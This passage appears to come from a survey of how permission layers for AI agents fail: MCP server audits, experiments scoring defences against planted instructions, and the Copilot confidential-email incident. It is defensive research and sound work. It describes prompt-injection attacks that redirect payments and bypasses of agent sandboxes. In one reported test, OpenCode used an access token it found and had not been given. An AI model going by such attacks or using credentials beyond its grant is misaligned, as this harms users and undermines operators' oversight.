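| Protection against forged logins is missing or weak | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The seriousness of the flaws is harder to judge because the paper gives no severity scores. The researchers obtained nine CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration. In the worst case, an attacker could take over a user's session and reach the accounts behind the server. To exploit open registration, however, the attacker must also persuade the user to open a link and approve a login. The researchers did not take over real accounts, and they don't say how many of the 119 servers would have allowed a takeover.

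Open registration is a weakness only when combined with other flaws, since legitimate new clients also need to register. PKCE doesn't protect against a malicious client that registers itself, because that client generates the secret itself. The user's best chance to notice something wrong is on the consent page, but on 72 servers that page omitted the callback address, which could have revealed the attacker.

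The result is also weaker evidence about MCP than it seems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of OAuth in general, in which 97 of 100 login providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed. Every server in their own sample offered automatic registration, so the figure of 114 can't be extended to servers where a person registers each client.

Operators can fix the three most common flaws by restricting which callback addresses a client may register, rejecting logins without PKCE, and showing the full callback address on the consent page. According to WorkOS, the July 2026 specification also deprecates automatic registration in favour of a document that describes the client, but this won't affect servers already running until someone updates them.

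### Servers that had no login to fail

All 119 of those servers had a safeguard that didn't fully work, but many others had none. Of the 7,973 servers that Zhou and colleagues confirmed, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without requiring a login. The researchers examined a random sample of these and found mostly tests and demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

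Padilla (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and audited 414 of them. He recorded an authentication weakness in 380, or 91.8 percent. But he counted servers without OAuth as weak even if they required an API key or a fixed token. A key can be adequate protection for a server with one user. Padilla reports that some fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, but doesn't say how many.

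His selection also raised the figure. He tested only servers that he could reach without logging in and left out those that rejected his first requests, so servers with a strict login were unlikely to be in the sample. A more useful number comes from one of his four scans, in which 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) accepted tool calls without any credential.

A tool server that requires no login provides little evidence of how a sound permissions layer fails, because it has no check that could go wrong. It can still leave a team's data exposed if the team relies on its harness for protection. The harness may correctly refuse every forbidden call while someone else reaches the same data by calling the server directly.

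Padilla also tested what the tools did with their inputs, and reported 68 vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when he wrote. In one server, epwforge, a tool for fetching web pages accepted any address, including internal ones that an outsider shouldn't reach. The fix limited it to approved sites. Padilla concluded that the tool could reach an internal service that issues cloud credentials, because a request to that service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection that timed out could look the same, so the access to credentials is less well supported than the missing restriction.

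Such findings are hard to follow up. Of the 464 servers in one scan, 193 were gone three days later, so Padilla couldn't tell whether anyone had repaired them.

### Caller identity confusion

A server can have a working login and still give one person's access to somebody else. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. Suppose a company runs an MCP server that lets agents read messages in Slack, a workplace chat service:

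1. An employee connects an agent to the server and approves access to Slack.
2. The server receives a Slack token and keeps it in memory, so that the employee doesn't have to log in again.
3. A different program connects to the server and asks for messages.
4. The server checks whether it has a Slack token. It does, so it forwards the request.
5. Slack receives a valid token and returns the employee's messages.

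The mistake is in step 4, where the server tests the wrong condition:

what the server tests: authorised(server, Slack)

what it should test: authorised(caller, Slack)

With only one caller, both conditions give the same result, so the fault doesn't show in ordinary use. It appears when a second caller arrives, perhaps long after the developer finishes testing. The server then becomes a confused deputy, much as meta-ads-mcp did when it used its operator's token for a stranger.

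Huang, Dai and colleagues collected the public code of 6,137 MCP servers to find out how common such faults are. Their program traced each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a permission check along the way. When a check's effect was unclear from the code, they ran the server on their own machines and tried the call. They classified 2,846 servers (46.4 percent) as insecure.

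That total combines several problems. Adding up the researchers' counts by category gives:

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No permission check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| A check during each call that is partial or relies on stored state | 1,639 |

The groups overlap because a server can have several tools. Stored authorization, the fault in the Slack example, is by far the smallest group, although the paper describes it as more prevalent than having no check. Some servers in the third group may also mistake one caller for another, since their checks can depend on earlier events too. Between 1,639 and 1,881 servers, depending on how far the last two groups overlap, had a check that didn't work, and these are the servers relevant to how a safeguard fails.

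The true share of insecure servers could be higher or lower. The same counts include 2,554 servers listed as secure and 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737 raises the insecure share to 52.7 percent. But the collection also includes local servers, which normally have no login because only the harness on the same machine connects to them. A missing check there is dangerous only if another program can reach the server. When Huang, Dai and colleagues examined 87 popular projects more closely, they found 8 with login problems that could let an outsider run commands.

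The fix is to tie each permission to the caller who obtained it. Huang, Dai and colleagues suggest that the server create a separate session for each connection, store the caller's identity and token in it, and refuse any call without a session. Their sample code, however, identifies the caller by comparing a name the client supplies with a stored one. Another program could supply the same name, so a real server needs proof of identity, such as a token it verifies.

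A later change to the protocol complicates this repair. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the July 2026 revision made the core of the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to remember earlier messages to handle the next one. A server built this way would have to establish the caller's identity from each request. This takes more work per call but leaves less stored authority for the wrong caller to inherit.

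### Tools that reach beyond their promised files

The usual concern with local servers is how much the tool can access. A developer who approves a call expects the tool to behave roughly as described, but the server can open any file the developer can unless its code or a sandbox prevents this.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, define the fault as follows. Let Reach(t) be all the file reads and writes that an outsider could cause by influencing the inputs to tool t, for example through a planted instruction. Let B(t; d) be those that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. The tool exceeds its promised scope when

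Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers and managed to start and classify 4,806. Of these, 787 (16.4 percent) could handle files although a language model had classified their purpose as something other than file handling. This mismatch is only a reason to look closer, because a note-taking or memory server may have to save files to do its job.

For stronger evidence, the researchers planted fake credentials outside a tool's expected folder and ran three tests. First, a request for the credentials had to succeed without a sandbox. Second, an ordinary request had to work inside a sandbox that allowed only the expected files. Third, that sandbox had to block the request for the credentials. These tests confirmed 150 cases, counted by tool rather than by server.

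In 38 of the 150 cases, the code already contained a check, but the request got past it. A common fault is to compare only the beginning of a path, so that a server allowed to read a folder called "project" can also read a neighbouring folder called "project-old". In the other 112, the description stated a narrow scope or the deployment implied one, but the code did nothing to enforce it.

Huang, Tang and colleagues used a language model to draft the expected boundaries and didn't measure how often it drew them correctly. They also conclude that sandboxes reliably contain the fault, but they counted only cases that passed the sandbox test. The 150 cases therefore show that a sandbox can contain the fault, not how often it does.

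Their best-documented examples are two further defects in Anthropic's mcp-server-git. In the first, a tool could create a repository in any folder the user could write to (CVE-2025-68143). The server's other tools then treated that folder's files as part of a repository, so a check that files lay inside the repository would have passed. The server should have checked the folder earlier, when the tool chose it. Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25.

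The other defect let a tool add files from outside the repository to its record of pending changes, which a later call could display (CVE-2026-27735). The server used a programming library that didn't check where the files were. In version 2026.1.14, Anthropic switched to Git's own command, which refuses files from outside the repository. He and colleagues advise using a library instead of starting a program, which avoids one class of defect, but here the library lacked a check that Git's command had.

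Neither repair would protect the .env file in the running example, because the file is inside the project, where the Git server is supposed to work.

### Checks that wrongly refuse

Audits look mainly for calls that succeed when they should fail. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started instead from problems developers had reported. For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, they read 833 GitHub discussions of confirmed faults and sorted them into 27 groups, three of which concern security.

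In the authentication group, a server may refuse a legitimate request because the token has expired or was lost in transit. In the token validation group, the token arrives, but its contents don't match what the server is configured to accept. This could happen if the server's address in the token differs slightly from the one in its configuration. The authorization group contains the opposite fault, in which the server lets a logged-in caller use a tool without checking whether the caller has permission to use it.

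Owotogbe and colleagues' examples of wrongful refusal overlap with their examples of other faults. They cite the same GitHub discussion for a lost token and two unrelated faults, and their example of a token mismatch is also their example of a server shutting down in the wrong order. One discussion can cover several faults, but the overlap makes these examples weaker evidence than separate reports would be.

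A survey of 55 server developers gives some independent support. Of these developers, 55 percent had encountered authentication faults, 42 percent token validation faults and 40 percent missing authorization checks. Of those who had encountered a missing authorization check, 73 percent rated it major or critical and 33 percent found it hard to diagnose, compared with 53 and 21 percent for authentication faults. The difference in diagnosis fits Saltzer and Schroeder's observation that people notice wrongly refused access sooner than wrongly granted access. Only about 1 in 20 of the developers invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

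Wrongful refusals can weaken security indirectly. A developer who can't find out why a server rejects valid tokens may switch off the audience check, and the server will then accept tokens meant for other servers.

### What these samples miss inside organisations

Internet scans can find a company's server only if it is visible from outside. Zhou and colleagues also dropped 316 servers, more than twice as many as they tested, because company access controls blocked the tests. Their sample therefore leaves out some of the better-protected servers. Internal servers are not necessarily safer, because developers may leave out a login if they expect the company network to keep strangers away. The exposed customer system shows what happens when that expectation is wrong, but it is a single case, and neither scan can show how often companies rely on the network instead of a login.

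An organisation can use scans of public code to assess public servers it has installed, but the scans don't cover servers that companies write for themselves and keep private. If a public server's code confuses one caller with another, the organisation's copy will too, unless a gateway in front of it gives each user a separate copy or blocks other callers.

The 150 file-scope cases apply most directly to office use. They concern programs that run on a developer's machine, and the same version with the same settings should behave the same way in an office unless a sandbox confines it. The number of organisations that run the affected tools is unknown.

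To get a variety of faults, Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 GitHub projects with the most fault reports, so their counts can't serve as failure rates. They add that companies may find security faults in private audits and never report them on GitHub. An organisation can use the 27 groups of faults as a checklist, but not to estimate how many faults it will find.

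## Experiments that test permission checks against a known policy

Advisories, scans and audits can show that a check failed, but rarely how often. Nobody counted the forbidden calls that reached those checks, and researchers often had to guess what the owners wanted. An experiment avoids both problems because the researchers set a reference policy in advance, test the check with calls that the policy permits and calls that it forbids, and count the wrong decisions.

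### Two error rates and the base rate

A check can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

wrong-permission rate = forbidden calls allowed ÷ all forbidden calls

wrong-refusal rate = permitted calls refused ÷ all permitted calls

Neither the wrong-permission rate nor the wrong-refusal rate means much alone, because a check can score zero on the first by refusing every request and on the second by allowing every request.

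What the rates mean for an operator also depends on the base rate, which is the share of calls that are forbidden in the first place. Researchers usually make this share large, because a test with few forbidden calls reveals little about them. In everyday work it is probably small. Take a hypothetical check that wrongly permits 5 percent of forbidden calls and wrongly refuses 2 percent of permitted ones, and give it 10,000 calls:

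| | Half the calls forbidden | 1 call in 100 forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | 5,000 | 100 |
| Wrongly permitted | 250 | 5 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 198 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 97.9% | 32.4% |

The check is the same in both columns, but in the second one two out of three refusals are mistakes. Users who meet refusals like that may well switch the check off. With base rate b, wrong-permission rate p and wrong-refusal rate r, the share of refusals that are justified is

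b(1 − p) ÷ [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)r]

A low base rate of forbidden calls also makes the check look better when it is judged by the calls it allows. In the second column, the policy permitted 99.95 percent of the calls that the check allowed. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though the check misses one forbidden call in 20.

Anthropic's own measurement shows that users approve 93 percent of permission requests, but the base rate of forbidden requests also limits what this figure can show. Unless more than 7 percent of all requests were forbidden, users could have rejected every forbidden one.

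### Measuring what a check would have allowed

Many experiments plant a malicious instruction in a document and count how often the agent carries it out. If the model ignores the instruction, the permission check never receives the forbidden call, yet the result looks the same as if the check had blocked it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sending calls directly to the check, so the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the score.

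The experiment used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, travel and office work. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice may also contain a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name can't distinguish them.

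Ajar follows AgentDojo's model solution step by step. At each step it offers the check some calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't, such as reading an unrelated file, changing the wrong payment or setting the wrong amount. This produced 10,471 tests, of which 9,039 were calls that the check should refuse. Some of those would do far more harm than others, so the main score weights them:

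leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people has a weight of 27.

Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, using Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wherever a defence relies on a model. Permission Assistant asks the model about each call. Progent has the model write rules for the task and revise them as results arrive, while AC4A has it write a policy once. CaMeL tracks where each value in a call came from. The fifth is Claude Code's auto mode.

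| Defence | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused, out of the same 316 | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3 to 2.5% | 92.4%, 89.0% |

In the rent payment task, for example, Permission Assistant allowed the correct amount and refused three wrong ones. Progent allowed all four, while CaMeL refused even the correct one, probably because the amount came from a notice that an outsider could have altered.

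The first four defences are too close in leakage to rank. Their confidence intervals overlap, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6 to 13.6 percent over three runs with identical input. Any of the five defences may decide differently when given the same call again. In repeated runs, each defence repeated its own decision on 91 to 98 percent of calls. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence for a check that uses a model than for one that applies fixed rules.

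Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under Progent. Revising the rules also helps Progent limit leakage. When Sharma and colleagues disabled these revisions, leakage rose to about 16 percent, while Progent still allowed about as many of the calls that tasks needed.

### How to read the result for auto mode

Auto mode leaked 30 percent, more than the other four. Sharma and colleagues also scored an ideal list that named exactly the tools each task needed but didn't limit how the agent used them. It leaked 35.5 percent, only slightly more than auto mode. Auto mode also allowed every call that the planted attack needed in 74 of 581 cases, or 13 percent, compared with 3 to 8 percent for the other four.

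But the reference policy in this experiment differs from the one auto mode is meant to enforce. Ajar counts every call the task doesn't need as a violation, even checking the account balance while changing the rent. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. Auto mode's leakage rises to 53.7 percent when all unneeded calls count equally, so many of the calls it allowed were minor. Not all of them were, since leakage is still 27.9 percent when the weight of the most harmful group is tripled.

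The method may also have worsened auto mode's results. Auto mode is available only inside Claude Code, so the researchers had to put an instruction in the agent's system prompt to get it to propose each call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for it. The instruction in the system prompt may have had a weaker effect of the same kind. The agent also declined to make some of the calls, so those calls never reached the check.

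Auto mode refused only 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls. A team that wants to catch destructive mistakes without interrupting its developers might accept this balance, but auto mode does not confine the agent to its current task.

AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27 percent of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for what a task needs. The researchers also could not show that lower leakage prevents attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence.

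### Permission that depends on the evidence

In Ajar, the forbidden call usually differs from the permitted one, but sometimes the two are identical. For example, an employee is allowed to issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager has revoked it. A reviewer that looks only at the call can't tell these cases apart.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios for *Same Operation, Different Permission*, each with four situations. The request and the policy stay the same across the four, but the evidence changes so that the request is allowed in two and forbidden in two. A reviewer that always gives the same answer is therefore wrong half the time. Three security specialists labelled the 200 situations independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

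The researchers tested eight reviewers, all based on language models, on 160 of the situations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard judged all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe rather than checking permissions, allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A team that installed it to enforce permissions would get almost no protection.

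A second set of 1,215 requests came from public examples for two authorization systems, Cedar and OpenFGA, whose engines supplied the correct answers.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, out of 448 | Lawful requests approved, out of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |

Qwen3.5-27B approved only one forbidden request, letting a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard refused to show another user an expense claim she had submitted. Some of these public examples may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. There is also little reason to use a model for policies already written in Cedar's language, since Cedar's engine can decide those requests.

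### Refusals that nobody decided on

Failing closed can hide how badly a reviewer performs, because the layer also refuses an action when it can't read the reviewer's answer.

Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out the policy's requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence in a fixed format. In their first run, none of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model denied only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because the software couldn't parse the model's answers. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through.

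The researchers then used a decoding method that forces the model to keep to the format. In the repeated runs, every answer became readable, and the layer permitted about 68 of the 80 lawful operations. It also permitted some forbidden operations: 6, 0 and 3 in three runs. An engineer who repairs the format only to reduce complaints might find that the layer has started to permit operations it used to stop. Engineers would have warning of this if they counted unreadable answers separately from denials.

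### What a second reviewer adds

To catch more mistakes, a team may require two reviewers to agree. Jing and colleagues worked out the results for every combination of the three models above. Adding Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the 9B model's 261 wrong approvals and only 8 lawful ones. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the 27B model's one wrong approval, but also 171 lawful ones.

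Whether that last tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often requests are forbidden. If one request in 100 is forbidden, these results imply almost 10,000 extra wrong refusals for each wrong permission that Safeguard prevents. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single error. The score of zero is also uncertain, because zero wrong permissions in 448 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7 percent.

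The figures also give a small test of whether the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Qwen3.5-9B approved 58 percent of the forbidden requests, so if its errors were independent of Safeguard's, it should have approved about 7 of the 12 that Safeguard approved. It approved 11. Twelve cases are few, but they suggest that the two models find some of the same requests hard. Both models approved 503 of the lawful requests, which is the number expected if their errors there were independent. In this pair, then, the second reviewer caught fewer wrong approvals than independent errors would predict, but it added as many wrong refusals as they would predict.

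All these tests evaluate one request at a time, so a reviewer with a perfect score could still miss the violations that Pandey and colleagues proved cannot be detected in any single run.

### Fixed rules compared with a model's judgment

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added fixed rules to an agent that was supposed to follow a policy from memory. The agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failed attempts, the agent left the booking records wrong without any tool reporting an error.

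The researchers wrote four gates, small programs that examine the proposed call and the current records before a change goes through. The first checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, and the second checks whether the baggage charge is right. The third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

With the gates, the share of tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. But in Sigdel and Baral's simulation, stricter checks made far more tasks fail. The airline's gates could help because a forbidden change would have made the task fail anyway, and the refusal gave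 the agent a chance to try something else. In one task, though, the agent kept running into the same gate and never succeeded.

The researchers compared each refusal with the correct solution:

| Gate | Refusals | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Reading before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate is a fixed rule, so it would repeat the same mistakes every time. Of its 42 refusals, 40 blocked something the agent should have done. Reddy and colleagues credit almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. But removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so the evidence for that is weaker than the gate's perfect record suggests. The researchers also didn't count the forbidden changes that got past all the gates, so the rate of wrong permissions is unknown.

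A gate of this kind can express a rule only if the call and the current records are enough to decide it. It can check fare class, insurance and flight times, which are in the database, but it can't apply rules that require resolving an ambiguity, interpreting a law or using human judgment. Where a gate does apply, persuasion can't change its decision. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them.

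Rules can handle some decisions that would otherwise need judgment. Jing and colleagues translated their 50 scenarios into formal rules about facts such as whether a delegation was still active. Two separate programs then reproduced 198 of the 200 expert labels, and the other two depended on an unclear point about who had issued an approval. Rules could therefore settle most of these cases once somebody had turned the text into facts. Doing that reliably for a new email or contract is harder and may still require a model. A company can reduce that need by recording delegations in a database instead of in messages.

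### Enforcement by the operating system

Both approaches inspect a tool call before it runs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and put the limits where the model can't influence them.

The researchers examined four open-source assistants that can read a user's files, run commands and send messages. OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a version rewritten for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. They first recorded which of nine protections each agent had. They then ran 16 attacks to test whether those protections worked, and observed the effects from the operating system instead of relying on what the agent reported.

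| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that applied to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 12 |
| Nanobot, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 15 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 16 |

OpenClaw had a written threat model and some policy enforcement, yet every attack succeeded. Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between its documented security plans and its code. For example, its audit feature recognised a risky programming construct in only one of several valid forms. IronClaw restricts the web addresses that its sandboxed tools may contact, but an attack that fetched an arbitrary address still worked. IronClaw did no better than Nanobot. Pirch and colleagues present IronClaw's seven failures as a good result, but fewer attacks applied to IronClaw because it has fewer features.

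The best evidence for the operating-system approach comes from five attacks on an agent's own files, settings and credentials. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. The other three agents ran in a sandbox during the tests, and only 2 of 15 attempts against them succeeded.

When GPT-5.5 replaced the original Qwen model, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. Most of the improvement came from the new model's greater caution, and OpenClaw's protections were as weak as before. A tester who had used only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that OpenClaw was the safer of the two. The researchers didn't adapt the attacks on OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, so the results don't rank the two systems fairly.

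Operating-system enforcement is coarse, however. NemoClaw's container didn't stop one user from reading or changing another's data, because both users' sessions ran inside it. Its network filter stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page but not from messaging a stranger. The agent needs the messaging service for its normal replies, and a filter that checks addresses can't distinguish those replies from messages to strangers. Such a filter would also miss an incorrect rent payment, because the payment goes to the same bank over the same connection whatever the amount.

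Pirch and colleagues also counted only wrong permissions. They didn't count wrong refusals or measure slower work or failed tasks, so a container in which the agent could do nothing would have had a perfect score. Sandboxes do have drawbacks in practice. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux, and a sandbox that protects .env can break a test suite that needs the password in that file.

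The three approaches can distinguish different things:

| Enforcement | What it can tell apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on tool calls | Tools, arguments and recorded facts, such as which payment a call changes | Can't use facts that nobody has recorded; repeats any mistake |
| A model's judgment | Written evidence, such as a message that revokes a delegation | Answers vary between runs; two models may share errors |
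| The operating system | Files, programs and network addresses, however the command is written | Can't separate two requests to the same permitted service |

The operating system is the best choice for protecting the .env file, because the policy concerns one file and there are hundreds of ways to read it. A payment limit belongs in a fixed rule, preferably in the payment tool so that it applies to every caller. A model is most useful where the permission depends on text, and a person should confirm its answer if a mistake would be serious. Because these checks examine different things, their errors may overlap less than those of two models reading the same request, but none of these experiments tested the checks together.

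### A gate that was on by mistake

In his experiment with a written rules file, Dhuri also tested a fixed gate between three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and a simulated web service. The gate blocked any request on a short list, and the agents' own permission prompts were switched off.

Agents attempted 11 forbidden requests in five of the 90 steps behind the gate. Three of those steps were without the rules file and two were with it, and all five involved OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 requests, but this is a small test, especially since seven came from one run. Even if the requests had been independent, 11 blocks in a row would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 24 percent. For a gate this simple, reading its list gives better assurance than the test.

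The gate worked correctly, but its list covered destinations, not credentials. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode found an access token in the project that it hadn't been given and used it, and the requests reached the service. The rules file told agents not to use such tokens. In OpenCode's five runs with that file, no request with a found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. The written rule may have helped with credentials, which the gate's list didn't cover, but five runs in each condition are too few to be sure.

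Dhuri had meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, to see what they did when nothing stopped them. But the launch script switched the gate on in every run except those in a third condition, which used a neutral file. With the gate on, the service's own log, which was meant to supply the main results, showed no forbidden requests with or without the rules file. Anyone who read only that log could have concluded that the agents had behaved perfectly and that the rules file made no difference.

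The gate's log recorded the blocked attempts, but the scoring program didn't read it. Dhuri had noted on three separate days that the script matched the plan, without rereading the passage about the gate. He found the error on November 12, more than two weeks after the runs. He then counted the blocked attempts from the log, but he couldn't determine what the agents would have done without the gate. In the neutral-file condition, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused 3 of them. These runs are a poor substitute for the missing data because the file was different and an agent may behave differently after a refusal.

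A short trial before the experiment could have caught the mistake. Sending one harmless request to a forbidden address in each condition and checking whether it arrived would have shown that the gate was on where it should have been off.

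## Incident reports from deployed systems

Sharma and colleagues' experiment used a simulated bank, so the wrong payments cost nobody any money. Incident reports describe checks that failed while people were relying on them, and sometimes how long the failure went unnoticed. Most of the facts come from the company responsible, though, which chooses what to disclose.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

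Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. In the "work" tab of its chat feature, it answers questions by searching the user's emails, documents and meeting notes. It can use only what the user is allowed to read, but some organisations want a stricter limit. Their staff mark sensitive items with a label such as "Confidential", and their administrators write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing items with that label. According to Microsoft, Copilot may still cite a labelled item but is meant to leave its content out of the answer.

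Copilot should therefore use an item only if it passes two checks:

use(user, item) only if may_read(user, item) and not excluded(label(item))

The second check acts as a permissions layer because it controls, separately from the model, what the assistant may take in. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives an example of the check working. An administrator sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

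In early 2026 the second check failed for users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot summarised labelled emails in them. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole conversations in those two folders, including emails the user had received.

In service alert CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". This suggests an implementation defect, since the customers had written their policies correctly and Copilot didn't follow them. But the code that searched the two folders may have skipped the policy check, which would make the fault a coverage gap. Or an update may have broken a check that used to work. Office 365 IT Pros wanted Microsoft to publish a post-incident report, partly to learn whether the fault had always existed.

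Microsoft later described the repair as a "configuration update", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. That description makes the cause harder for outsiders to determine, though it doesn't contradict the alert, because a company can switch off faulty code by changing a setting.

Customers found the fault, and few other people knew about it for the next four weeks.

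| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Customers report the fault | 0 |
| February 3 | Microsoft issues its service alert | 13 |
| February 10 | Microsoft states that a fix is rolling out | 20 |
| February 18 | The news site BleepingComputer makes the fault public | 28 |
| February 20 | The fix has reached most affected environments | 30 |

The fault may have existed long before it was first reported. According to CPO Magazine, it is unclear when Copilot began summarising confidential emails. Microsoft (2025) had planned to finish releasing the email rule to all customers in September 2025, so if the fault was there from the start, it went unreported for more than four months.

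A fault like this is easy to miss, because someone who asks about a project and gets a useful summary has no reason to complain and may not remember which emails had a label. At least during its preview in 2025, the rule produced no alerts or audit records, and administrators could not simulate a policy. They could still have tested the rule with a labelled message, but a test that used only the inbox would have passed. Office 365 IT Pros asks how Microsoft tests its software before release, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items.

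The alert didn't attract much attention either. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* attributes this to the alert's mild wording. Microsoft first wrote that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", although users had in effect reported that it was bypassing a data-protection policy. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes a clearer sentence, in which Microsoft acknowledged that the emails had a confidential label. The administrator at Office 365 IT Pros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although it had affected the administrator's own organisation. The organisation had already received the fix by then, so the Project Bunny test shows how Copilot behaved after the repair.

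Microsoft classified the incident as an advisory, a category that Windows Report says usually indicates limited scope. Outsiders can't check this because, as TechInformed points out, Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations or emails the fault affected.

### Whether the controls "remained intact"

Microsoft told journalists that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see".

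The claim about access is plausible. Nothing in the reports suggests that the first of the two checks failed, so an employee couldn't have used Copilot to read a colleague's drafts. TahawulTech, drawing on BBC News, reports that a notice about the fault appeared on a support dashboard of the NHS, Britain's public health service, which said the fault hadn't exposed patient information.

But this defence would fit any failure of the DLP rule, however serious. Customers wrote the rule to keep Copilot away from items that the user is allowed to read. It makes no difference for items the user can't read, because the first check already keeps Copilot away from those.

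The claim that the data-protection policies remained intact is true of the written policies, which nobody had changed, but not of the policy that was enforced. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, therefore calls the incident a failure in policy enforcement. Office 365 IT Pros insists that "a policy is a policy", though it accepts that exposing drafts may matter less because the user hasn't shared them with anyone.

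Microsoft conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is supposed to exclude protected content. Microsoft and its customers agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a control has failed if nobody new has seen the information. The customers have the better argument, because the system did something that their policy forbade. The harm depends on why an organisation had the rule. A company that only wanted to keep secrets from other employees may have lost nothing, but a law firm that had promised not to put a client's correspondence through an AI system would have broken that promise, whoever read the summary.

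Confidential content could also reach Copilot even when nothing malfunctioned. The rule for files covered only those stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, so Copilot could still process a labelled document on a laptop. On February 19, the day after the first press report, Microsoft announced that it would extend the rule to every storage location (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave May as the expected completion date and later changed it to June.

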